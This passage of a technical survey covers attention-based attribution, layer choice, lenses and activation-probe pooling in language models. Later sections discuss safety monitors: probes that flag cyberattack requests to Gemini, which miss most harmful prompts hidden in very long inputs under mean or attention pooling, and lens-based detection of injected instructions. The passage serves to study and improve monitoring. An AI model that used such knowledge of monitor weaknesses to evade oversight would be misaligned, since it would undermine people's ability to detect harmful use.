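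Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and least to routine calculations. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four digits for each 6 and answered 20. It then converted the number to decimal, got 19, and eventually realised that the leading zero doesn't count. The heads' attention peaked at sentences that started a new calculation or stated a result, and these peaks divided the trace into recognisable stages. But because steps 1 and 2 use means, a short sentence such as "Let me check that" could score highly because of a single token.

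### Testing the important sentences

Bogdan's team used resampling to test whether these sentences affect what follows. They generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write something else there. A sentence is important if later sentences become more or less likely when the model replaces it with one that has a different meaning. A related measure of importance is a sentence's effect on the final answer, and in the binary-digits problem the decision to convert to decimal had the largest effect.

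The attention scores from 64 receiver heads had an average correlation of only 0.22 with resampled importance, though the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Attention is therefore a weak indicator of which sentences matter. It may be useful as a first filter that takes little compute, since resampling needs hundreds of generated solutions per sentence, but it would miss many important sentences.

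A second test, attention suppression, blocked all attention to one sentence in every head and layer. The team measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. These changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 overall, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The receiver-head scores correlated with the effects of suppression at 0.19. As with other ablations, some of the changes may reflect disruption to the model.

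The suppression test examined sentences, not the heads that pointed to them. To test the heads, the team ablated them while the model solved 32 problems, 16 times each. It compared them with the same number of other heads from the same layers:

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
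| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 removed, the gap between receiver and control heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02). This is some evidence that receiver heads matter more than others, but showing it required removing over a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads were the majority in some late layers, so the control group had to include some of them. The p-value reflects variation between problems, not between possible sets of control heads.

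The same types of sentence received the most attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, although the team needed 64 heads instead of 16 to see clear differences. Attention was more concentrated on the top sentences in the Qwen reasoning model than in the ordinary Qwen model, but the Llama pair showed no such difference.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since used receiver heads to pick out key sentences in work on stopping others from copying a model by training on its reasoning. In a later attempt to extend the ablation test, removing receiver heads from Qwen3 14B had no significant effect. The attempt was small, and its main experiments, on the two distilled models, used a single maths problem, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. But there is still no good evidence that receiver heads play a special role in reasoning models generally.

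## How should layers be chosen or combined?

A token's influence on the output may pass through a different head and position in every layer. No single layer's attention weights show the whole route, so researchers who want one map for the whole model have to combine layers. For activations, one well-chosen layer is often enough, because the residual stream at each layer already includes what earlier layers added.

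### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which is still a common baseline. It has three steps:

1. In each layer, it averages the attention weights over all heads.
2. It adds the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and halves the result. The diagonal stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Halving makes every row sum to 1 again.
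3. It multiplies the matrices of all layers together.

If $A^{\ell}$ is the averaged matrix in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity, then

$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 \left(A^{\ell} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat A^{L} \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of the final vector at position $i$ comes from input token $j$. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the matrix multiplication computes the product of the weights along each path from the token to the position, then adds these products together.

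Take three tokens, each of which attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Every layer then has

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With two layers, information from the first token can reach the third position by three paths. It can move there in the lower layer and stay (1/6 × 2/3), go through the second position (1/4 × 1/6), or stay at the first position in the lower layer and move in the upper one (1 × 1/6). These products add up to about 0.32. The same calculation for the other two tokens gives the third position a row of about (0.32, 0.24, 0.44).

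### Why deep rollouts point to the first token

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) in every layer. Any share that reaches the first token stays there, while every other position passes part of its share to earlier positions in each layer. With enough layers, almost all of the share ends up at the first token, regardless of the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves this for a model without residual connections and shows that the convergence is exponential in the number of layers.

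In the example, each position takes half of its vector from attention and half from the residual stream. The table also shows what happens if only a tenth comes from attention:

| Layers | Third token's row, half from attention | Third token's row, a tenth from attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.32, 0.24, 0.44) | (0.07, 0.06, 0.87) |
| 10 | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.30, 0.19, 0.50) |
| 32 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) |
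| 80 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.97, 0.03, 0.00) |

The standard rollout is useless here at 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B. Attention sinks make the problem worse in real models. Abnar and Zuidema tested their method on models without a causal mask, and warned that in decoders it would favour the first tokens unless researchers corrected for how many positions each token can attend to.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed half with a share $\lambda_\ell$ that differs between layers:

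$$R^{\ell} = (1-\lambda_\ell)\, I + \lambda_\ell A^{\ell}.$$

They estimate $\lambda_\ell$ from the vectors in the attention and residual branches as the model runs. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the collapse depends on the sum of these shares over all layers. The rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum grows without limit as layers are added, as it does with any fixed share, but later tokens keep some of the weight if the sum stays finite.

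To check the method, the team measured how much the output depended on each position, both with gradients and by blanking out tokens. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.09 for the new version. The usual half-and-half rollout did about as badly as rollout without residual connections. The better profiles were often U-shaped, with early and recent tokens having more influence than those in the middle, as in the ten-layer row of the table above.

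This is strong evidence that the fixed half is wrong for deep models. However, the profiles are averages over many texts, and a method can predict how much the 50th position usually matters without identifying the important words in a given prompt.

### Flow, gradients and relevance

Attention flow, also from Abnar and Zuidema, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest amount that can flow from a position back to an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the earlier example, a name reaches the last token through a question mark, with weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Attention flow gives this path 0.5, while multiplying the weights gives 0.3.

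Flow takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by up to 16 for flow. They tested both methods on a six-layer model that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw attention correlated with this ranking at 0.29, rollout at 0.71 and flow at 0.70. For a larger model trained to classify film reviews, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and all three correlations were only 0.09 to 0.14.

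Rollout and flow give the same map whichever token the model predicts, because they use nothing but attention weights. Gradient-weighted attention takes the prediction into account. Let $y$ be the score of the predicted token and $g_i$ the gradient of $y$ with respect to the head output $o_i$. Since $o_i$ is the sum of the vectors $a_{ij} W_O v_j$, multiplying an attention weight by its own gradient gives

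$$a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \left(a_{ij} W_O v_j\right).$$

This measure is positive if the vector copied from position $j$ pushes the model towards its prediction and negative if it pushes the model away from it. The measure depends on how later layers use the vector, whereas the contribution weights described earlier compare the vector with the head's output.

Relevance propagation starts with the score of the predicted token and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a component's relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed, ideally without changing the total. It can also pass through the MLPs, which rollout ignores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores for each head with gradients, removes the negative contributions, and carries the result through the layers.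 The more recent AttnLRP adapts the propagation rules to a transformer's non-linear steps.

### Tests on decoder-only models

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with newer methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Its method, MACS, uses only the attention of the token the model is currently processing. In each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives to an input token. It multiplies this weight by 0.8, adds 0.2, and multiplies the results across layers. A token with weights of 0.4 in two layers scores 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27, while one with 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18. MACS therefore gives higher scores to tokens that receive steady attention across layers. Adding 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling to zero when one layer gives it no attention.

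The team gave the model 350 questions about short passages and checked how highly each method ranked the words of the correct answer. For faithfulness, they hid up to 20 per cent of the passage from the model's attention, once starting with the lowest-ranked tokens and once with the highest-ranked. The faithfulness score is the difference between the two in how closely the new output resembled the original. They measured memory and speed separately, on a summarisation task:

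| Method | Ranking of answer words (1 is perfect) | Faithfulness | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 16.1 GB | 7.5 |
| Random scores | 0.11 | −0.01 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.15 | 0.08 | 42.6 GB | 3.0 |
| AtMan (changes attention and measures the effect) | 0.32 | 0.06 | 16.3 GB | 1.7 |
| AttnLRP | 0.57 | 0.32 | 24.1 GB | 3.5 |
| MACS | 0.60 | 0.32 | 18.0 GB | 5.7 |

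Rollout was barely better than random at finding the answer, and it used the most memory. It needs the rows of every position in every layer, whereas MACS needs one row per layer. The paper reports that rollout used 62 per cent more memory, but its own figures show an increase of 165 per cent. Even that figure excludes the texts on which rollout ran out of memory.

The ranking scores are too high in absolute terms, because Lan and colleagues used each method's best score across all the tokens in the model's reply. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which token gives the best score. AtMan produces only one map for the whole reply, so its score didn't benefit from this choice. MACS and AttnLRP were about equal on the faithfulness scores, which don't have this problem. Taking the mean over heads instead of the maximum lowered the ranking score of MACS from 0.60 to 0.57, so how it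 combines layers probably matters more than how it combines heads.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that the design of a test can determine which method scores best. An existing test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and measures how much of the original prediction remains. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more words and gets a better result. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while the last layer's attention kept 17. Random scores got the better result, 0.132 to 0.052.

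Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They tested eight methods and random scores on five datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. No method was clearly best at identifying words sufficient to preserve the prediction. Most beat random scores only when more than half the words were kept.

They also measured how much the prediction changes when the important words are removed. Their own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, its average is 0.55, compared with 0.57 for the last layer's raw attention. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM did only slightly better than random scores, with 0.520 compared with 0.499.

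Results for rollout are similar in models that read images. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of an image that each method rated most important and measured how much the model's confidence fell. In BakLLaVA, removing the parts chosen by rollout had about half the effect of removing those chosen by raw attention (6.1 against 11.5). The methods were roughly equal in two other models. The DEX-AR method computes gradients of the attention weights separately in each layer and adds them up. It scored 18.1 on BakLLaVA, though the differences between methods were small on a harder question-answering dataset.

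Researchers who have only attention weights would therefore do better with a method like MACS than with standard rollout. Those who can also run a backward pass could use relevance propagation, which performs about as well but takes more memory and time.

### Where activations are easiest to read

Many researchers use the last layer's activations by default. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best layer was often near the middle, and its average score was 2 to 16 percentage points above the last layer's. The models included two families of decoder-only transformers, BERT, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

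This is probably because the last layer has to predict the next token. If a review ends with "I would watch it", the last layer has to predict "again". The overall opinion of the film is useful for this prediction in earlier layers, but the final vector doesn't have to keep it in a form that a simple classifier can read.

Other layer sweeps mostly give similar results, though the peak isn't always in the middle. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several kinds of model that peak in middle or late layers. In multilingual models, the similarity between vectors for the same content in different languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then fell. This fits the idea that the first and last layers deal with a particular language and the layers between them deal with meaning.

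Skean and colleagues link the pattern to how models learn. They measure how many directions the token vectors of a text spread over. If $p_r$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the $r$-th main direction, their measure is

$$S = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r.$$

The entropy of how the vectors' squared length is distributed across directions is 0 if all vectors lie along one line and 2.3 if they spread evenly over ten directions. In Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. The researchers who measured the drop interpret it as compression that removes irrelevant detail. Massive activations could produce a similar drop, since one enormous vector at the first token would put nearly all the squared length along one direction.

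Of five image models, four were most accurate at the last layer. The fifth was most accurate in the middle, and it was the only one that predicts the next patch of an image, as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-token training causes middle layers to do better than the last. It can't be the only cause, because BERT shows the same pattern and is trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

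Middle layers are therefore a good first choice when a probe is meant to detect a general property of a text, such as its topic or tone. Later layers are better for studying the next token. Neither rule identifies the layers that the output depends on, as the counting models described earlier showed.

### The best of many layers

A layer, like a head, can score best by chance, so a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test result will overstate the probe's accuracy. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80 per cent at each of 80 layers, and the test set has 200 texts. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 87 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but if the 80 layers behave like 10 independent ones, the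 best will still average about 84 per cent.

When the best of many intermediate layers is compared with the last layer, it can win by luck. Skean and colleagues report that some intermediate layer beats the last in nearly every task, but in a model with 24 equally good layers, luck alone would produce that result in 23 of 24 tests. Their average gains over 32 tasks are better evidence, especially the larger gains. An earlier study of the same question, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a gain of at least 2 per cent from "selecting the best-performing intermediate layer". If the selection used the same scores as the comparison, part of that gain is luck.

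Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on separate validation texts and using the test set only once. Plotting all the layers also helps, because a broad peak over many neighbouring layers is more convincing than a spike at one. Skean and colleagues suggest a way to choose without labels. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, several measures of the activations, including how little they change when typing errors are added to the text, were strongly related to task scores. Confirming the choice on a few labelled examples is still wise, since a relationship in one small model may not hold in others.

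### One layer, joined layers or learned weights

Instead of choosing one layer, a researcher can join the vectors from several layers end to end. A linear probe can then use the differences between layers, which it can't get from a single layer or from an average. For example, subtracting the vector after layer 20 from the vector after layer 40 leaves exactly what layers 21 to 40 added. However, joining all 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama gives 655,360 numbers per token, and a probe with that many inputs can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set.

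Learned weights keep the vector short. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first reduce the tokens in each layer to one vector $h^{\ell}$ and then combine the layers. In the simplest learned version, a vector $w$ gives each layer a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_\ell = \tanh(w \cdot h^{\ell}), \qquad \beta_\ell = \frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad h = \sum_\ell \beta_\ell h^{\ell}.$$

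The weights depend on the activations, so they can differ from one text to the next. A linear classifier then reads $h$. The study compares this "scoring gate" with fixed pooling, which takes the mean or maximum, and with a small attention network that has up to 35 million parameters. All three also use the same technique to combine tokens. On ToxicChat, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, they reached these F1 scores:

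| Model | Fixed pooling | Scoring gate | Attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

The gate needs only about 100,000 parameters. Training the Llama probes on a different safety dataset lowered their ToxicChat scores to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9. The order stayed the same, but every probe became much less reliable. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 settings per dataset and chose among them using validation data, which avoids the problem described above.

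These results don't show how much of the gain comes from combining layers, because the learned versions also combine tokens differently. The closest comparison with a single layer is on three sentiment datasets, where the study cites earlier results from SentriLlama. That method cuts the same Llama model off at a selected layer and trains a classifier there:

| Method | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Six emotions |
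|---|---|---|---|
| One selected layer | 95.8% | 95.9% | 82.2% |
| Scoring gate, all layers | 95.1% | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| Attention network, all layers | 95.2% | 95.4% | 87.7% |

One well-chosen layer was slightly better than a combination of layers for simple positive-or-negative judgements, but combining layers helped with the harder task. This is only a rough guide, because the classifiers also differ in other ways.

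Meyoyan and Del Corro also looked at the gate's layer weights. For prompts that the probe flagged correctly, layers 17 to 28 of 28 received above-average weight. For harmless prompts, most of the weight went to the last two layers. They take the absence of a dominant layer as evidence that safety information is spread over the network, but the gate's formula rules out a dominant layer. Tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so with 29 vectors (28 layers and the input) no layer can get more than 21 per cent of the weight. A gate without that limit would be a fairer test.

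Combining layers adds some delay. A pass through the Llama model took 26 milliseconds per prompt on its own, 31 with the gate and 40 with the attention network. Running a separate safety model first took 88 to 123 milliseconds in total. A single-layer probe can be faster if the software stops after the chosen layer, but only when the model doesn't also have to answer the prompt.

### Lenses: reading a layer as a prediction

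A lens translates an activation into next-token probabilities, so researchers can see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this with the model's own final steps. It applies the last normalisation $\eta$ and the matrix $W_U$ that turns the residual stream into token scores:

$$Q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \eta(h^{\ell})\right).$$

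This often works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent information in directions that $W_U$ doesn't read. The tuned lens, from 2023, therefore learns a correction for each layer, a matrix $M_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$Q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \eta(M_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\right).$$

Training adjusts the correction to minimise the KL divergence between $Q_\ell$ and the model's final prediction. It needs no labelled examples, because the model's own output is the target. A researcher can then summarise each layer by its five most likely tokens instead of storing 8,192 numbers.

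### How OmniLens cuts the cost

Trained lenses require a lot of computing resources for large models because $M_\ell$ has as many entries as the square of the residual stream's width, which is 67 million in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) wanted lenses at six places in every layer, including the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP. Those 482 lenses have 32 billion entries in total, almost half the number of parameters in the model.

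Their framework, OmniLens, starts with the identity and learns only a small change to it:

$$M_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_\ell A_\ell,$$

where $A_\ell$ here is a learned matrix of $r$ rows, $B_\ell$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $r = 64$, each lens has about 1.06 million parameters, 98.4 per cent fewer than before. All 482 together have about 509 million.

In the team's tests on GPT-2 small, the small lens and the full one agreed on the most likely token 89 per cent of the time at the last layer, 70 per cent averaged over all layers, and only 57 per cent in the first layer. A larger $r$ is therefore better for studying early layers. Training the small lens directly also matters. Training a full lens and then compressing it to the same size raised the error at the last layer by 54 per cent, whereas direct training kept it within 7 per cent.

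The second saving is in memory during training. Comparing two predictions exactly requires a score for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. OmniLens has two shortcuts:

- Top-k compares only the tokens that the model considers most likely and ignores the rest. With 256 tokens, this reduced peak memory on GPT-2 small from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. The lens learns a slightly different target, which does little harm in late layers but much more in early ones.
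- Top-k+IS also draws a random sample of the unlikely tokens and weights them so that, on average, the result equals the full comparison. It used 8.2 GB, and its average error over all layers was close to that of full training (0.637 against 0.600).

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the full set of 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama 3.1 405B, they ran eight training steps with one lens per layer on 96 GPUs. This shows the software works at that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce a useful lens.

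### What a lens can and can't locate

The predictions at successive layers can reveal an attack even when a single layer looks normal. Pettyjohn's team recorded these predictions for ordinary multiple-choice prompts and flagged prompts whose sequence of predictions looked unusual. The average AUROC was 0.997 on the five tasks where earlier work had reported almost perfect detection of injected instructions. Detection was harder on two science quizzes, where OmniLens scored 0.80 and 0.67 with the 70-billion-parameter model and the logit lens scored 0.68 and 0.56.

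Lenses can also help choose a layer for an intervention. One technique improves answers to questions that require two facts by adding the missing intermediate fact to the residual stream. At a deliberately strong setting, the layer that OmniLens picked gave 61 per cent of the best possible improvement in an 8-billion-parameter model and 82 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter model. Always using the last layer gave 34 and 66 per cent.

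In a test on toxic language, the lens was a poor guide to where to intervene. The team ranked six types of component in the 8-billion-parameter model by how many toxic words their lenses showed and by how much changing them reduced toxicity. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity but were the most effective place to intervene. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.43, but with only six types, one this strong in either direction arises by chance about 40 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows only that visible toxicity can't be relied on to find the right component, not that it indicates a poor place to intervene.

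A trained lens may also show a word too early. Because it is trained to predict the model's final output, it can learn that a certain activation usually leads to "Paris" even if the model hasn't yet computed the answer at that layer. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method described by Pettyjohn and colleagues, avoids this by measuring how a small change to the activation would affect the output on average. It therefore shows what the activation tends to make the model output, rather than what the model will eventually predict.

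*Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses that differ only in their training texts can show different tokens for the same activation. A surprising token that a trained lens shows at one layer is more credible if the logit lens, which has no training texts, shows it too.

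## How should activations be pooled over the tokens of a text?

A probe on one layer gets a separate activation for every token, but researchers usually want to know something about the whole text, such as whether a conversation is risky. They therefore need a rule that turns many token scores into one. The choice of rule often changes accuracy by only a few points on short texts, but on very long ones it can determine whether a probe catches nearly every case or almost none.

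### The pooling rules

Let $h_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens, and let $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ be a linear probe's score for that token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the first six rules in this table:

| Rule | Score for the text | Reason to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | The last token can attend to everything before it |
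| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | Every token counts equally |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | One revealing token is enough |
| Rolling mean | $\max_t \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j$ | Finds the highest-scoring passage of $m$ tokens |
| Softmax | $\sum_t \beta_t s_t$, with $\beta_t \propto e^{s_t/\phi}$ | High scores count more, but the rest still count |
| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, with $\alpha_t \propto e^{q \cdot h_t}$ | Training determines which tokens count most |
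| MultiMax | $\sum_k \max_t\,(v_k \cdot y_t)$ | Finds the strongest token for each of several signals |
| Covariance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (L^\top h_t)^\top W\, (R^\top h_t)$ | Detects properties that occur at the same tokens |

The weights $\beta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ each sum to 1 over the text. In the softmax rule, a token's own score sets its weight. The temperature $\phi$ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. A very large $\phi$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the maximum.

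An attention probe learns two vectors. The query $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines its score. These weights are separate from the model's own attention weights. A token with a high score can have little effect on the result if its weight is low. For one prompt in McKenzie's study, $v$ gave a high score to a worrying word, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classed the prompt as low-stakes.

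*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, introduces MultiMax. A small network first turns each token's activation into a shorter vector $y_t$. Each of several heads then scores every token along the head's own direction $v_k$ and keeps the highest score. The probe adds up these scores.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used covariance pooling, which other researchers had introduced earlier the same year. The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ each reduce an activation to a few numbers, and covariance pooling averages the products of those numbers over the tokens. Suppose each token has two numbers, and one text contains the tokens (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while another contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts have a mean of (0, 0), so a mean-pooled linear probe gives them the same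 score, but the average product of the two numbers is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second. Because covariance pooling still averages over tokens, it has the same trouble with long texts as mean pooling.

### Pooling before or after scoring

As shown earlier, averaging the activations and then applying a linear probe gives the same result as averaging the probe's scores for each token. The same is true of any weighted sum whose weights are fixed and sum to 1. However, taking the maximum before applying the probe can give a different result from taking it afterwards.

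Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a probe has weights (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each dimension first instead gives the vector (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0. With weights (1, 1), the pooled vector scores too high instead of too low, at 6, when both tokens score 3.

Taking the maximum of each dimension has another weakness in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary and rotating them changes the result. The maximum of the probe's scores does not change, because rotating the probe along with the axes leaves every token's score the same.

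When a probe is non-linear, averaging the activations before applying it can give a different result from averaging its outputs. For example, suppose a probe replaces negative values with zero, and two tokens have the values 1 and −1. Applying the probe to each token gives 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Averaging the values first gives 0, and the probe's output is then also 0.

### How length changes a score

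Suppose that 20 tokens in a text score +8, all the others score −1, and the probe flags any text with a pooled score above zero. Over 100 tokens the mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 8 - 80 \times 1}{100} = 0.8,$$

so the probe flags the text. Over 10,000 tokens the mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 8 - 9{,}980 \times 1}{10{,}000} = -0.98,$$

and the probe misses it, although the same 20 tokens are still there. The mean reaches zero at 180 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph.

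Lowering the threshold for long texts doesn't help much. Replacing the 20 tokens with ordinary ones would change the mean by $180/n$, which is 0.018 at 10,000 tokens and 0.0002 at 900,000. The means of harmless texts will usually differ by more than that.

The maximum has no such dilution. It is 8 however long the text is. But every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 crosses the threshold, and tokens are independent, the share of harmless texts that the probe wrongly flags is

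$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent for texts of 100 tokens and 63 per cent for texts of 10,000. To keep false alarms at 1 per cent for the longer texts, only one harmless token in a million may cross the threshold. In practice, high-scoring harmless tokens tend to occur together, for example in an article about burglary, so the false-alarm rate would rise more slowly with text length.

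Softmax weights might seem to solve the dilution problem, since they can concentrate on a few tokens. They only postpone it. If the exponent for the 20 important tokens is $g$ higher than for the others, their combined share of the weight is

$$p = \frac{20e^{g}}{20e^{g} + (n - 20)},$$

and the pooled score is $8p - (1-p) = 9p - 1$. Each ordinary token gets only a little weight, but a long text has a great many of them. To keep $p$ constant, $g$ has to rise by about 2.3 every time the text becomes ten times longer, and a trained probe's $g$ doesn't change with the length of the text.

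Here are the pooled scores for the same 20 tokens in texts of three lengths. The softmax row uses a temperature of 5, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The attention row assumes $g = 5$, and the rolling mean assumes that the 20 tokens are next to one another:

| Rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Softmax | 4.4 | −0.89 | −1.00 |
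| Attention | 7.8 | 1.1 | −0.97 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rolling mean of 10 tokens | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The rolling mean combines useful properties of the mean and the maximum. One stray harmless token with a score of 8 raises the mean of a ten-token window only to −0.1, so the probe doesn't flag the text. But the important tokens have to be close together. If the 20 tokens were spread evenly over 10,000, no window would contain more than one of them, and the probe would miss the text.

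A related rule takes the highest value reached by an exponential moving average of the token scores, in which each new token gets half of the total weight. This smooths much less than a ten-token window. After a long run of tokens scoring −1, one token scoring 8 raises the average to $\frac{1}{2} \times 8 + \frac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 3.5$, so a single token can still cause a false alarm.

### Gemini and million-token prompts

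Kramár and colleagues saw both kinds of error in practice. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used about 3,200 training examples, none of them very long, and also set the thresholds on short texts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to a million tokens that were mostly ordinary code.

For the long tests, the team added a rule that combines attention with a rolling window. Within each window of $m = 10$ tokens, it takes the attention-weighted average, and then it keeps the highest average:

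$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

The weights in each window sum to 1, so tokens elsewhere in the text can't dilute them. The error rates on the long prompts were:

| Pooling rule | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
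| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Mean pooling and ordinary attention pooling failed as the arithmetic predicts. The paper describes attention pooling as "overtriggering" on long texts, but its figures show that attention pooling almost never flagged long texts. MultiMax caught nearly everything but raised more false alarms. Even so, its token scores had to be very reliable. If the harmless prompts averaged 900,000 tokens and tokens were independent, a false-alarm rate of 7.8 per cent would mean that only about one token in 11 million set off an alarm.

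Small differences in the first column don't mean much. Most of these rates are consistent with a test set of 231 harmful prompts, which would mean that MultiMax missed one and rolling attention missed seven. The difference in false alarms is more reliable, since MultiMax flagged 63 of 812 harmless prompts and rolling attention flagged 10.

The comparison with the mean is not entirely fair, because the mean-pooled probe was linear, while the attention and MultiMax probes included a small network. Kramár's team also found that its linear probes did poorly on ordinary datasets, with a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 in earlier work with logistic regression. The team attributes this to training settings chosen for larger probes. Dilution is still the most likely reason for the failure on long prompts, because the ordinary attention probe had the small network and missed almost as many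 of them as the mean-pooled probe.

A researcher who looked only at the team's main measure would have overlooked these failures. Ordinary attention scored 3.5 per cent and MultiMax 5.4 per cent, where lower is better, even though ordinary attention missed 88 per cent of the harmful long prompts. The measure averages the errors over nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

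Training an attention probe on long texts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations no longer fitted in the memory of Google's processors, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. For comparison, one layer's activations for a million tokens take about 16 GB in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Rolling attention had nearly the same error rates without training on long texts.

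False alarms from a probe matter less if a second model checks them. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the prompts the probe was uncertain about. With fewer than a tenth of the prompts passed to Gemini, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. In such a system, a pooling rule that rarely misses is worth using even if it raises some extra false alarms.

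### When the evidence is spread over the text

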